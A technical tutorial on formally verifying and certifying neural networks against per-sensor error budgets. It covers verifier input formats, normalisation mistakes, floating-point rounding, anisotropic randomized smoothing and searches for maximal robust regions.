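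The largest radius can account for most of the looseness in the bounds. Suppose a neuron's value before ReLU is c at the measured data point and can move by r in either direction. The neuron is undecided only if r is larger than |c|, and the upper line then overestimates the ReLU output by at most (r² − c²)/(2r). For the first neuron, with c = 0 and r = 0.6, this maximum error is 0.3. Halving the radius of x_1 reduces it to 0.175, but halving the radius of x_2 reduces it only to 0.275. A more accurate sensor can therefore speed up a proof if it replaces the one that widens these ranges most.

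Calculating a bound takes essentially the same time for a vector of radii as for a single one. Total verification time differs with the number of undecided neurons and the splits they require. A budget that keeps most radii small can be much faster to verify than a uniform ball at its largest radius, although a difficult property close to failure may still take a long time.

### Writing the budget down

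The competition's language, VNN-LIB, describes the counterexample that the verifier should look for. In version 1.0, after declaring the variables, the example becomes:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.5))
(assert (<= X_0 1.5))
(assert (>= X_1 0.9))
(assert (<= X_1 1.1))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

The last line sets the constraint y ≤ 0, the opposite of the desired property. If the verifier returns "unsat", no data point satisfies the query, so the property holds. If it returns "sat", it has found a counterexample.

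VNN-LIB needs a lower and an upper limit for each input, even when every input has the same radius. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an image property with 792 inputs that fits on one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Unequal radii change the numbers in such a file without making it longer.

Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. As Roy and colleagues explain, it has a precise grammar and requires the author to declare the type of number that the network uses. After a line with the version number, the same query reads:

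```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.5) (<= X[0] 1.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.9) (<= X[1] 1.1)))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions, and the organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, also accepts plain text files with one condition per line:

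```
x0 >= 0.5
x0 <= 1.5
x1 >= 0.9
x1 <= 1.1
y0 <= 0
```

α,β-CROWN reads VNN-LIB files and also has a Python interface, in which the limits are two lists:

```
x = input_vars(2)
y = output_vars(1)
solver = ABCrownSolver(model, x, y)
box = (x >= [0.5, 0.9]) & (x <= [1.5, 1.1])
goal = (y[0] > 0)
constraints = IOConstraints(
    input_vars=x, output_vars=y,
    input_constraints=box, output_constraints=goal)
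result = solver.verify(constraints=constraints)
```

This interface takes the desired property, y > 0. The last condition in a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample instead, so copying it here would check the opposite property.

Vehicle is a higher-level language that translates properties into queries for Marabou. Its published image example gives every pixel the same number, epsilon. Making epsilon a vector gives each input its own radius:

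```
@network
f : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [1]

reading : Tensor Rat [2]
reading = [1.0, 1.0]

epsilon : Tensor Rat [2]
epsilon = [0.5, 0.1]

withinBudget : Tensor Rat [2] -> Bool
withinBudget d = forall i .
  -(epsilon ! i) <= d ! i <= epsilon ! i

@property
robust : Bool
robust = forall d .
  withinBudget d => f (reading + d) ! 0 > 0
```

This format gives the radii explicitly, so a reviewer can compare them with the sensor specifications without first calculating them from the limits, as the other formats require.

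Some inputs don't suit an interval. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a yes-or-no value stored as 0 or 1, for which verification files commonly allow everything from 0 to 1, including meaningless values such as 0.97. If a switch sensor might be wrong, an engineer can instead run one proof with the input fixed at 0 and another with it fixed at 1.

### Normalise the limits, not just the reading

Normalising an input to between 0 and 1 divides its radius by the input's range. A common mistake is to normalise the data point but leave the radius in the sensor's unit. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies a controller with six inputs for a small drone modelled on a gliding seed. The pitch angle runs from −0.93 to −0.07 radians, so its radius is divided by 0.86. The horizontal position runs from 0.48 to 41.7, so its radius is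 divided by 41.22.

Suppose the sensors are accurate to 0.01 radians and 0.1 units of position:

| Input | Correct normalised radius | Radius left in sensor units | Result of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch angle | 0.0116 | 0.01 | 14% too small |
| Position | 0.0024 | 0.1 | 41 times too large |

The oversized position radius will probably make the proof fail, and someone will investigate. The undersized angle radius is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without covering all the errors the sensor can make.

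Passing the radius through the same normalisation function as the reading is even worse. The function subtracts the minimum, so the position radius becomes (0.1 − 0.48)/41.22, or about −0.009. With a negative radius, the lower limit is above the upper limit, so the box is empty. A verifier can then correctly report that any property holds, because the box contains no input that violates it.

The safest procedure is to calculate x̂ − ε and x̂ + ε in the sensor's unit and normalise each limit as if it were a reading. A script can then check that the normalised reading lies between them. An engineer can also run the verifier on an obviously false claim, such as y > 1,000. If the verifier proves the claim, the box is probably empty.

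Including the normalisation in the network also works, because the limits can then stay in physical units. Kessler and colleagues did this for CORA, which did not support normalised inputs directly. Vehicle's developers designed the language so that users can write the normalisation into the specification and the software translates it.

### What current verifiers can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The winner's 1,982 proofs cover 59% of them, and the rest are either false properties or problems it couldn't prove. Ladner and colleagues list how many inputs can vary in each benchmark, as well as the size of the networks:

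| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Parameters in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 |
| Image generation from a distance | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 3.6 million |
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | about 150,000 | 138 million |

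Verifiers attempt problems of these sizes but don't always succeed. The list suggests that they can handle sensor networks with a handful of uncertain inputs, even when the networks are large. PyRAT, which came third, splits the inputs for small problems. For larger ReLU networks, it splits the neurons and runs many calculations at once on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN can also use a graphics processor to bound tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

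Even a small network can take a long time to verify, because the time depends on the weights and the property being checked as well as the number of neurons. The drone controller had only 11 hidden neurons, but Kessler and colleagues had to put two copies of it into one file to compare its outputs at two data points. At a normalised radius of 0.01, Marabou timed out before checking 100 data points for three of the four output tolerances they tried. It completed all four for a controller of the same size that the team had trained to resist perturbations.

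Some tools can answer "unsat" without a proof. SobolBox, which came twelfth in the competition, estimates the output's limits from samples and an optimisation search. Its developer describes its "unsat" answers as high-confidence but unsound. NNV has a mode for large networks that provides only probabilistic guarantees. The competition's output format doesn't distinguish these answers from proven ones, so a certificate needs to name the method and settings as well as the tool.

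### When the deployed network rounds its numbers

The difference between exact and rounded arithmetic can matter even for the two-neuron network. Suppose the network only has to satisfy y ≥ 0, with a radius of 0.5 for both inputs. It does in exact arithmetic, because the minimum of y is exactly 0.

Most networks use single precision, a 32-bit format. At x_1 = 0.8 and x_2 = 0.5, a computer using this format rounds 0.8 + 0.5 down slightly, subtracts 1 and gets 0.29999995 for h_2. It gets 0.30000001 for h_1, so y is about −0.00000006 and the property fails. If it subtracts 1 from 0.8 before adding 0.5, it doesn't need to round these steps and y is exactly 0. The same network can therefore satisfy the property on one machine and violate it on another.

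This rounding error does not threaten the proof for the budget (0.5, 0.1), whose lower bound of 0.3 is about five million times larger. For an ordinary network, an engineer can measure how much the outputs differ between the verification software and the deployed hardware, then require a bound comfortably above that difference. This is a sensible precaution but not a proof, because the measurements cover only some data points.

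Verifiers can also round their own calculations outward, so that each interval always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues proved that this isn't enough if the deployed network might add its numbers in a different order. The order can depend on details not usually considered part of the network, such as how many images it processes at once. One of their deliberately manipulated networks, running on a graphics processor, classified 98% of test images correctly when it received ten at a time, but only 0.1% when it received them one at a time.

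If the order of operations, precision and rounding rules are fixed and known, a verifier that follows them exactly can cover the deployed network too. Declaring 32-bit numbers in VNN-LIB 2.0 fixes only the precision, because the standard network file format doesn't specify the order. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the ordering problem, but networks that use it need different tools because mainstream verifiers work with real numbers.

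The competition faces the same difficulty when it judges counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed small violations of the input limits, so a true property could be judged false. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers check its output by running the network in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that proved the property.

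## Can certificates based on random noise handle unequal radii?

Randomized smoothing can handle unequal radii. It only runs the network many times on copies of the data point with random noise added, so it avoids the limits on network type that the previous section's verifiers face because they follow bounds through the layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee that most later work builds on in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. With the usual Gaussian noise, the method certifies ellipsoids, and covering a box of sensor errors with an ellipsoid can take a lot of noise.

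### How a majority vote becomes a certificate

A smoothed classifier g can be built from any classifier f. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input, runs f, repeats this thousands of times, and returns the label that f gives most often. In this section, σ refers to the noise that an engineer adds on purpose, not the sensor's own noise.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every data point whose Euclidean distance from x̂ is less than σr, where

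r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, r is 2.33.

The proof is easiest to picture with two labels. Moving the data point also moves its cloud of noisy copies. Among classifiers that assign label A to 99% of the original cloud, the one that loses its majority for A soonest has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement, 2.33σ from the data point. When the data point has moved 2.33σ, the boundary cuts the cloud in half and the vote is tied. Any other classifier in this group keeps its majority for A until the point has moved at least that far.

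The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be a huge network or include ordinary software. In the satellite example, f could in principle be the histogram program and the network together, with the smoothing noise added to the raw recording.

The certificate applies to g, not to f running alone. A vehicle that relies on the certificate therefore has to run the vote on every sensor reading. The vote may be almost tied near the edge of the certified region, and the software may then have to abstain.

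The certificate is also statistical, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. The software instead counts votes and computes a lower bound that is correct with a chosen confidence, often 99.9%. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote only establishes that p_A is at least 0.9993, which limits r to 3.20. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 3.81. The 0.1% risk that the bound is wrong is separate from the risk that a sensor exceeds its budget. If the true values lie within the budget 95% of the time, the probability that they do and the bound is also correct is at least 94.9%.

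Networks that estimate a quantity are harder to smooth usefully. Cohen and colleagues cite a related theorem about averaging an output that has fixed limits. Suppose a network estimates remaining life between 0 and 500 flights, and its average over the noisy copies is 250. The theorem guarantees that this average changes by no more than ten flights only if the data point moves by at most 0.05σ, so the noise has to be 20 times as large as the perturbation.

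### Unequal noise gives an ellipsoid

Adding equal noise to every input is common even with sensor data. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026), for example, uses it to certify a gas classifier against perturbations within a ball. When some inputs are in metres and others in degrees, equal noise makes as little sense as a uniform radius.

The remedy is the rescaling that earlier turned unequal radii into equal ones. Give input i noise with standard deviation σ_i, and divide that input by σ_i. In the new units all the noise is equal, so the theorem applies. Converting back to the original units gives the condition

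√((δ_1/σ_1)² + ... + (δ_n/σ_n)²) < r

where δ_i is the perturbation of input i. If the noise has a covariance matrix Σ, the left-hand side becomes √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Either way the region is an ellipsoid. With independent noise, input i can move by up to σ_i r if the others stay put.

Eiras and colleagues proved this by bounding how quickly the vote can change. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, Hong and Hong (2022) derived an equivalent theorem but stated it only for the largest ball inside the ellipsoid, whose radius is r times the smallest σ_i. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) extended the rescaling argument to other norms and kinds of noise. They say their approach gives tighter certificates than that of Eiras and colleagues, but the two formulas are identical for Gaussian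 noise.

To find out whether an ellipsoid covers a sensor budget, an engineer only has to check a corner of the box, by putting each radius ε_i in place of δ_i. The three-sensor example, with its budget of 10 m, 2.5 m/s and 0.5°, shows how much the choice of noise matters. Its score is linear, and for a linear score smoothing leaves the labels unchanged and finds the exact distance to the boundary. Any loss therefore comes from the shape of the region:

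| Noise proportional to | Distance alone | Speed alone | Bearing alone | Multiple of the budget that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same number for all inputs | 4.8 m | 4.8 m/s | 4.8° | 0.47 |
| Sensor error bound | 17.9 m | 4.5 m/s | 0.9° | 1.03 |
| 1 ÷ network sensitivity | 23.1 m | 2.9 m/s | 11.5° | 1.03 |
| √(error bound ÷ sensitivity) | 22.7 m | 4.0 m/s | 3.6° | 1.29 |

The last choice gives 1.29, which is also the exact answer for the box. It uses the network's sensitivity to shape the noise, which is legitimate because the radii that the ellipsoid has to cover still come from the sensors. The third choice gives the largest volume of any ellipsoid aligned with the inputs, nearly 11 times that of the second, but covers the budget no better.

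These figures assume that p_A is known exactly. If the noise equals the sensor error bounds, as in one version of the second row, r has to exceed 1.73 to certify the budget. The true value is 1.79, but the allowance for sampling typically reduces it to about 1.76 with 100,000 copies and 1.72 with 10,000, so the smaller vote would usually fail.

### The noise needed to cover a box

Suppose the noise is proportional to the sensor errors, so that σ_i = cε_i. At a corner of the box every input is off by its full ε_i, and the left-hand side of the condition is √n/c. Covering the corners therefore requires

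c ≥ √n / r

The table gives the smallest c, taking p_B as 1 − p_A:

| Inputs | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | All 100,000 copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 216 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

With five sensors, noise about as large as the error bounds is enough. With 216 distance readings, each accurate to 10 cm, the noise must have a standard deviation of 63 cm, and the classifier must still give 99% of the noisy copies the same label. If fewer copies get the same label, r shrinks and the required noise grows further, so there may be no value of c that works.

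Cohen and colleagues showed that no proof can certify a larger region if the class probabilities are all that is known about f. Noise spread evenly over a box does worse, even though the error budget is also box-shaped. With p_A = 0.99, the formula that Hong and colleagues list requires its standard deviation to be 2.3 times the error bound for five inputs and 93 times for 216.

Shared errors reduce c, because n is then the number of independent error sources instead of the number of readings. If the only error in a window of 30 readings is a constant bias, the engineer can add the same random shift to all 30, and c falls from 2.4 to 0.43.

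Image classifiers become less accurate as noise increases. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were right on 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Newer systems remove some of the noise before classifying. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that one such system was right on 74% of ImageNet images at σ = 0.5 and 56% at 1.0.

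On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 3,072 inputs each, the same approach certified 57% of images within a Euclidean radius of 0.5. A ball of that radius is just large enough to contain the box in which every pixel can change by 2/255. If every pixel can change by 8/255, the ball needs a radius of 1.74, and the certified share drops to about 7%.

Sensor budgets may be easier to certify than the image budgets. If five inputs each have an error bound of 1% of their range, the noise needed at p_A = 0.99 is also about 1% of the range, far less than in the image tests. For 216 inputs it is 6%, which could reduce accuracy more. The loss depends on the network and on whether it was trained with similar noise.

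The vote also takes time. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds on a powerful graphics card to process 10,000 copies of each CIFAR-10 image, but their system had well over 100 million parameters. An ACAS Xu network has only 13,000, so 10,000 runs need about 130 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can finish in well under a second. For larger networks on small devices, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, 2026) replace most of the sampling with direct calculation. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

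### Methods that shape the noise to enlarge the region

Most research on unequal noise tries to certify as large a region as possible around each image. None of the methods below sets the region's proportions from a sensor specification.

ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues, starts from the best equal noise for a data point. It then adjusts each σ_i over 100 optimisation steps to increase the ellipsoid's volume, while trying to keep the best equal-noise ball inside. The other two methods train a small network to generate the noise for each image. The network also sets the noise's mean, which shifts the image before the vote. Hong and Hong intend this to move the image towards the centre of its class.

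The papers report certified accuracy, the share of images that the method both classifies correctly and certifies within a given Euclidean radius. For unequal noise, this is the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid:

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, equal noise | 43% | 22% | 37% | 19% |
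| Eiras and colleagues | 77% | 53% | 62% | 42% |
| Hong and Hong | 68% | 55% | 49% | 39% |
| Hong and colleagues | 81% | 77% | 58% | 50% |

The comparison is rough because the networks and training differ. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, Hong and colleagues report only 34% for ANCER at radius 1.0, but that figure is for a network trained in another way, and ANCER's best result was 53%. Eiras and colleagues also tried adapting equal noise to each data point, which certified 62% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5. So part of their gain over fixed noise comes from adapting the noise to each data point rather than from varying it across inputs.

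An engineer with a sensor budget should not expect similar gains. Eiras and colleagues warn that a fixed choice of unequal noise can do much worse than equal noise, and noise proportional to sensor errors is a fixed choice. Their method also requires the ellipsoid to contain the best equal-noise ball, which can work against a sensor budget. In the three-sensor example, the only ellipsoid that contains this ball without crossing the decision boundary is the ball itself. If the requirement were enforced exactly, the method would return the first row of the table, which doesn't cover the distance sensor's error budget.

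Hong and colleagues also tested noise that varies between pixels but is the same for every image. Noise learned from the whole dataset enlarged the certified volume considerably but improved the radius only modestly. A hand-designed pattern with less noise in the centre of the image slightly reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, as measured by radius.

### When the noise depends on the data point

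The smoothing theorem applies when the votes at x̂ and at the perturbed data point use the same noise. If a program chooses the noise based on the data point, a perturbation can also change the noise, and the certificate may be false.

A certificate can be wrong if the noise depends on the input. Suppose a classifier f with one input returns A for positive numbers and B for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 1,000 for positive readings and −1,000 for the others. At a reading of 0.01, all the noisy copies are close to 1,000, so 100,000 votes for A give a certified radius of 3.8. But at −0.01 every vote is for B, so a perturbation of 0.02 changes the label even though it is well within the certified radius.

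Hong and colleagues answer that their noise depends only on the clean data point and stays the same for all perturbed versions of it. That makes the theorem valid, but a deployed system has only the reading, not the clean data point, so it would have to choose the noise from the reading. Keeping the noise fixed at the reading's settings doesn't solve the problem in the example either. The classifier that adds 1,000 returns A for a true value of −0.01 only because it returns A for almost everything.

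It is unclear whether the trained generators do anything this extreme, though Hong and colleagues did observe large shifts. They certified 97% of handwritten digits at a radius of 2.25, compared with 40% for the best earlier method. We can't safely assume that a system that computes its noise from perturbed readings is this robust. Hong and Hong's theorem also assumes fixed noise, but their generator changes the noise depending on the image.

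Eiras and colleagues recognise the problem and store each certified region in memory to check later data points against it. In their reported results, the system abstains whenever two regions overlap. This rarely happened with separate photographs, but consecutive sensor readings are usually close together, so their regions would overlap constantly. At ten readings a second, the memory would hold 36,000 regions after an hour, and searching it takes longer as it grows. The outcome can also depend on the order in which the readings arrive.

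Sun and colleagues offer a cleaner solution. They proved that noise can vary between data points as long as it is constant throughout each certified region. One smoothed classifier picks a noise level from a short list, and its certificate gives a radius within which that choice can't change. A second smoothed classifier uses that noise level to label the data point, and its certificate gives a second radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two certificates' probabilities of error add up.

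With noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, this method certified 45% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, against 39% for the strongest earlier method tested. Fixed noise of 0.25 certified 57% at that radius but no images at radius 1.0. The second vote raised the time per image from 14 to 23 seconds. Every input still gets the same noise level, but an engineer could first divide each input by its sensor error bound and then use the method to choose the multiplier c.

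Sensor specifications can cause the same soundness problem. If a range finder is accurate to 1% of its reading, noise proportional to the error bound changes with every reading. Adding the noise to the natural logarithm of the distance avoids this, because a 1% error changes the logarithm by about 0.01 at any distance, so the noise can stay fixed. The software then converts each noisy copy back to metres before running the network. If a specification combines a percentage with a fixed amount, an engineer could use the largest error bound in the operating range.

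### Switches and categories

Gaussian noise doesn't suit discrete inputs such as a mode or a switch position. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to the continuous inputs and randomly replace some of the discrete ones. Their certificate covers up to d discrete changes together with a continuous perturbation of limited Euclidean size.

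A label may stay the same under a wrong switch position alone or a distance error of 10 m alone, but change when both happen at once, so two separate certificates would not establish robustness to the combination. The joint proof uses a ratio: how much more likely each noisy copy would be if the data point had been perturbed. In the worst case, the classifier no longer returns label A on the copies where this ratio is highest. The ratio is the product of a discrete part and a continuous part, so a large value of one can make up for a small value of the other. The method finds a single cut-off for the product by numerical search.

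Delattre and colleagues tested this on census records that mix numbers and categories, using a linear classifier to predict income. They certified over 30% of the records up to a radius of 1.9 standard deviations of the data with no categories changed, but none beyond 0.75 with two changed.

Their main test was a safety filter for combinations of images and text. On 100 examples, the average image radius was 3.76 when an attacker could also append one token (a word or part of a word), compared with 3.99 for a certificate covering the image alone. The filter flags a combination as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies are unsafe, rather than by majority vote, so these radii are not comparable with the earlier ones. The joint certificate took about 500 seconds per example, compared with 156 for the image alone.

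The continuous inputs all receive noise with the same σ, but dividing each input by its sensor error bound would give unequal radii here too. For one or two switches, a separate proof for each switch setting also works, with noise added only to the continuous inputs.

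## How much error can each input tolerate, and what can be done when it is too little?

A verifier normally takes an error budget for each sensor and reports whether it can prove the property. An engineer often also needs to know how close a successful proof came to failing, or which sensor has to improve after a failed one. To find out, the engineer keeps the network fixed and searches for error radii that the verifier can certify.

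### The largest multiple of the budget

The simplest search keeps the budget's proportions and changes only its size. For a budget ε, the scale factor t is the largest number for which the property holds at every data point x with

|x_i − x̂_i| ≤ t ε_i for every input i

If t is above 1, the network tolerates any error within the sensors' specifications, and some larger errors too. In the three-sensor example, t is 1.29.

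If each radius is two standard deviations of Gaussian noise, t also determines a confidence level. For example, t = 1.29 increases each radius to 2.58 standard deviations. For three independent sensors, this raises the probability that all the errors lie within the certified set from 87% to 97%.

Since a proof at one size covers every smaller size, an engineer can find t by binary search. In the example, the verifier finds a proof at t = 1 and a counterexample at t = 2. Five more runs, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow t to between 1.28 and 1.31. Counterexamples can shorten the search. Suppose the counterexample at t = 2 has errors of 14 m, 3.5 m/s and 0.6°. These are 1.4, 1.4 and 1.2 times the sensor bounds, so the property already fails at t = 1.4 and the engineer can skip the run at t = 1.5.

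With a mixed-integer solver, the engineer can skip the search by making t a variable and solving for the smallest value at which the label can change. The constraints stay linear, so this is the same kind of problem as an ordinary robustness query, though it can take longer to solve.

With an incomplete verifier, the search gives only a lower limit on t. MathWorks' tutorial *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* varies two of the five inputs by a percentage of their values. The verifier proves the property at 3%, but at 8% the expected result is "unproven" because the bounds have become too loose. The network may well tolerate 8% or more. Only a counterexample sets an upper limit, so a careful report gives the largest t with a proof and the smallest t with a counterexample.

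The runs in a binary search repeat much of each other's work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reduces this repetition by storing conflicts, which are combinations of on/off neuron states that the verifier has already ruled out. Each run reuses the conflicts from all earlier runs with larger radii.

In a test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds. The program found the radius within the time limit for 185 images, compared with 160 without reuse. More than 800 images remained unsolved, even though the network had only two hidden layers of 256 neurons. All pixels had the same radius in this test, but the method would also work for multiples of a sensor budget.

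### One input at a time

A single factor doesn't show which sensor limits it. One way to find out is to search for the largest radius one input can have while all the others stay at their measured values.

Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, define this measurement for each input and call it sensitivity, with a smaller value meaning a more sensitive input. Their guidance draws on a formal analysis, done with Pakdamanian, of a network for cars that share control with the driver. They suggest using a verifier such as Marabou to find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction and to prove that no smaller one does.

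They also describe a version that searches for one particular wrong label. In their example, a network predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast, and the proof only has to show that no perturbation turns "fast" into "slow". Turning "slow" into "fast" seems more dangerous when a car is about to hand back control, and an engineer could measure each input's tolerance for that mistake instead.

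A tolerance measured with exact values for all other inputs is too generous for choosing sensors, because the other sensors have errors too. It is more useful to give the other inputs their normal radii first. In the three-sensor example, the two methods give very different answers:

| Input | Sensor error bound | Tolerance if the others are exact | Tolerance if the others have their normal errors |
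|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 m | 40 m | 19 m |
| Speed | 2.5 m/s | 5 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
| Bearing | 0.5° | 20° | 5° |

The last column shows how much one sensor's error bound could increase if the other two stayed the same. The speed sensor's bound could increase the least, to 1.45 times its current value, while the bearing sensor's could increase to ten times its current value. An engineer can use only one of these allowances at a time, because each uses up the whole remaining margin.

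In a nonlinear network, tolerances measured one input at a time can miss a weakness. Suppose a network raises an alarm only if temperature and pressure are both high. When both readings are normal, either one can be wrong by any amount without triggering the alarm, so each input appears to have unlimited tolerance, even though moderate errors in both at once can trigger it.

Some inputs can take any value in their range without affecting the decision, even when they all vary at once. The same work on learned conflicts describes a search for these inputs. The search frees a group of inputs, uses the verifier to check whether the label can change, and fixes the group again if it can or if time runs out. On 70 images of traffic signs, the search left an average of 844 inputs fixed. For a machine with a dozen sensors, the search would list those that could fail together without changing a particular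 decision.

### Searching for the largest region

Researchers have mostly looked instead for the set of radii that gives the largest certified region. Liu and colleagues measure the region's size by its volume, which for a box is proportional to the product of the radii. They maximise the sum of the logarithms of the radii, Σ log ε_i, which is largest at the same radii as the product and is easier to compute with.

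A verifier's bounds mostly change smoothly as the radii change, so the method can calculate how much the certified score difference would fall if each input's radius grew slightly. Inputs whose radii have little effect on this difference can have large radii.

The search has to increase the volume without losing the proof. Let v be the certified lower bound on the score difference, minus a small safety constant, so that the proof succeeds when v is at least zero. With a single rival class, the method minimises

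−Σ log ε_i + λ(v − y) + (ρ/2)(v − y)², where y = max(0, v + λ/ρ)

The first term rewards large radii, and the other two penalise a failed proof. The multiplier λ starts at zero, and after each round the program adds ρ(v − y) to it. If the box was too large, v is negative and y is zero, so λ becomes negative and the same failure is penalised more in the next round. This is the augmented Lagrangian method. Its final answer may still break the condition slightly, so the program shrinks all the radii by 1% at a time until the proof succeeds.

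Liu and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. They trained some networks normally and others on perturbed images with a uniform radius of 0.1, which is called adversarial training. The average radius in the table is the geometric mean over all pixels:

| Images and training | Accuracy | Uniform radius | Average unequal radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
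| Digits (MNIST), normal | 99.2% | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 |
| Digits, adversarial | 98.1% | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), normal | 90.4% | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Clothing, adversarial | 88.4% | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| House numbers (SVHN), normal | 84.3% | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| House numbers, adversarial | 78.2% | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

Unequal radii help most on the adversarially trained networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that these networks depend on fewer pixels, so the radii of the irrelevant pixels can grow a great deal. On one digit, some pixels had a radius of about 0.4, four times the radius used in training. For a network distinguishing 1 from 7, the smallest radii were around the horizontal stroke that only the 7 has.

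The volumes themselves are hard to interpret. A digit has 784 pixels, so increasing the average radius by only 18% makes the volume about 10⁵⁷ times as large.

The pattern of radii was usually almost the same from image to image. Liu and colleagues compared patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of radii have identical proportions and about 0.75 for random ones. The average was 0.977 for a normal network and 0.996 for an adversarially trained one. If sensor networks behave similarly, the same input will limit most decisions, and replacing one instrument could help with almost all of them. But the lowest similarity for the normal network was only 0.50, so an engineer should check many data points before replacing an instrument.

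### A search guided by a more exact verifier

The boxes found this way often stop well short of the decision boundary because they depend on loose bounds. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* presents MaRVeL, which uses a mixed-integer verifier instead. This verifier is more accurate, but its results don't change smoothly with the radii, so MaRVeL needs another way to decide which sides of the box to move.

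MaRVeL starts with a box that contains only the measured data point, then repeats these steps:

1. A fast verifier rules out the rival labels that cannot win anywhere in the box.
2. The mixed-integer verifier finds the weakest points, where the remaining rivals come closest to winning.
3. If the property holds, the program calculates how the score difference changes around the weakest points and moves the sides of the box accordingly, giving weight to both size and safety.
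4. If the box contains a counterexample, the program returns to the last proved box and permanently fixes the sides that had moved past the counterexample.

The search ends when every side is fixed or progress becomes too slow. The last proved box is a valid certificate. Under ideal conditions it is also maximal, meaning that no side can move outward without including a counterexample. The practical version takes shortcuts, such as limiting each solver run to 100 seconds, so its box may not be maximal.

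On a toy problem with two inputs, the best box could be calculated by checking a grid. MaRVeL's boxes had 93% of the best average width, compared with 26% for the earlier methods. On images and PDF files, MaRVeL's boxes were 5.1 times as wide as those from earlier methods, but the search took about 20 times as long, averaging 34 minutes per data point.

Part of this improvement comes from the verifier and not from the unequal radii. The table gives average widths for four of the networks:

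| Network | Uniform, fast verifier | Unequal, Liu and colleagues | Uniform, mixed-integer verifier | MaRVeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, smaller network | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Digits, smaller network | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.196 |
| Digits, larger network | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.068 | 0.10 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.047 |

For the smaller digit network, the stronger verifier alone made the uniform box three times as wide, and MaRVeL's search then multiplied the width by 2.7. The comparison also favours MaRVeL because its search maximises the sum of the widths, whereas the earlier methods maximise volume. An engineer with time for only one improvement might therefore do better to use a stronger verifier and keep the sensor budget's proportions.

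### Regions with different tolerances up and down

MaRVeL's boxes can extend further on one side of the data point than the other. Li and colleagues, who introduced separate downward and upward radii, maximise the sum of log(ε⁻_i + ε⁺_i), which increases with the total width of each interval regardless of how that width is split around the reading. In MaRVeL's tests, Li and colleagues' regions were barely wider than the symmetric ones, for example 0.027 against 0.026 on the smaller digit network.

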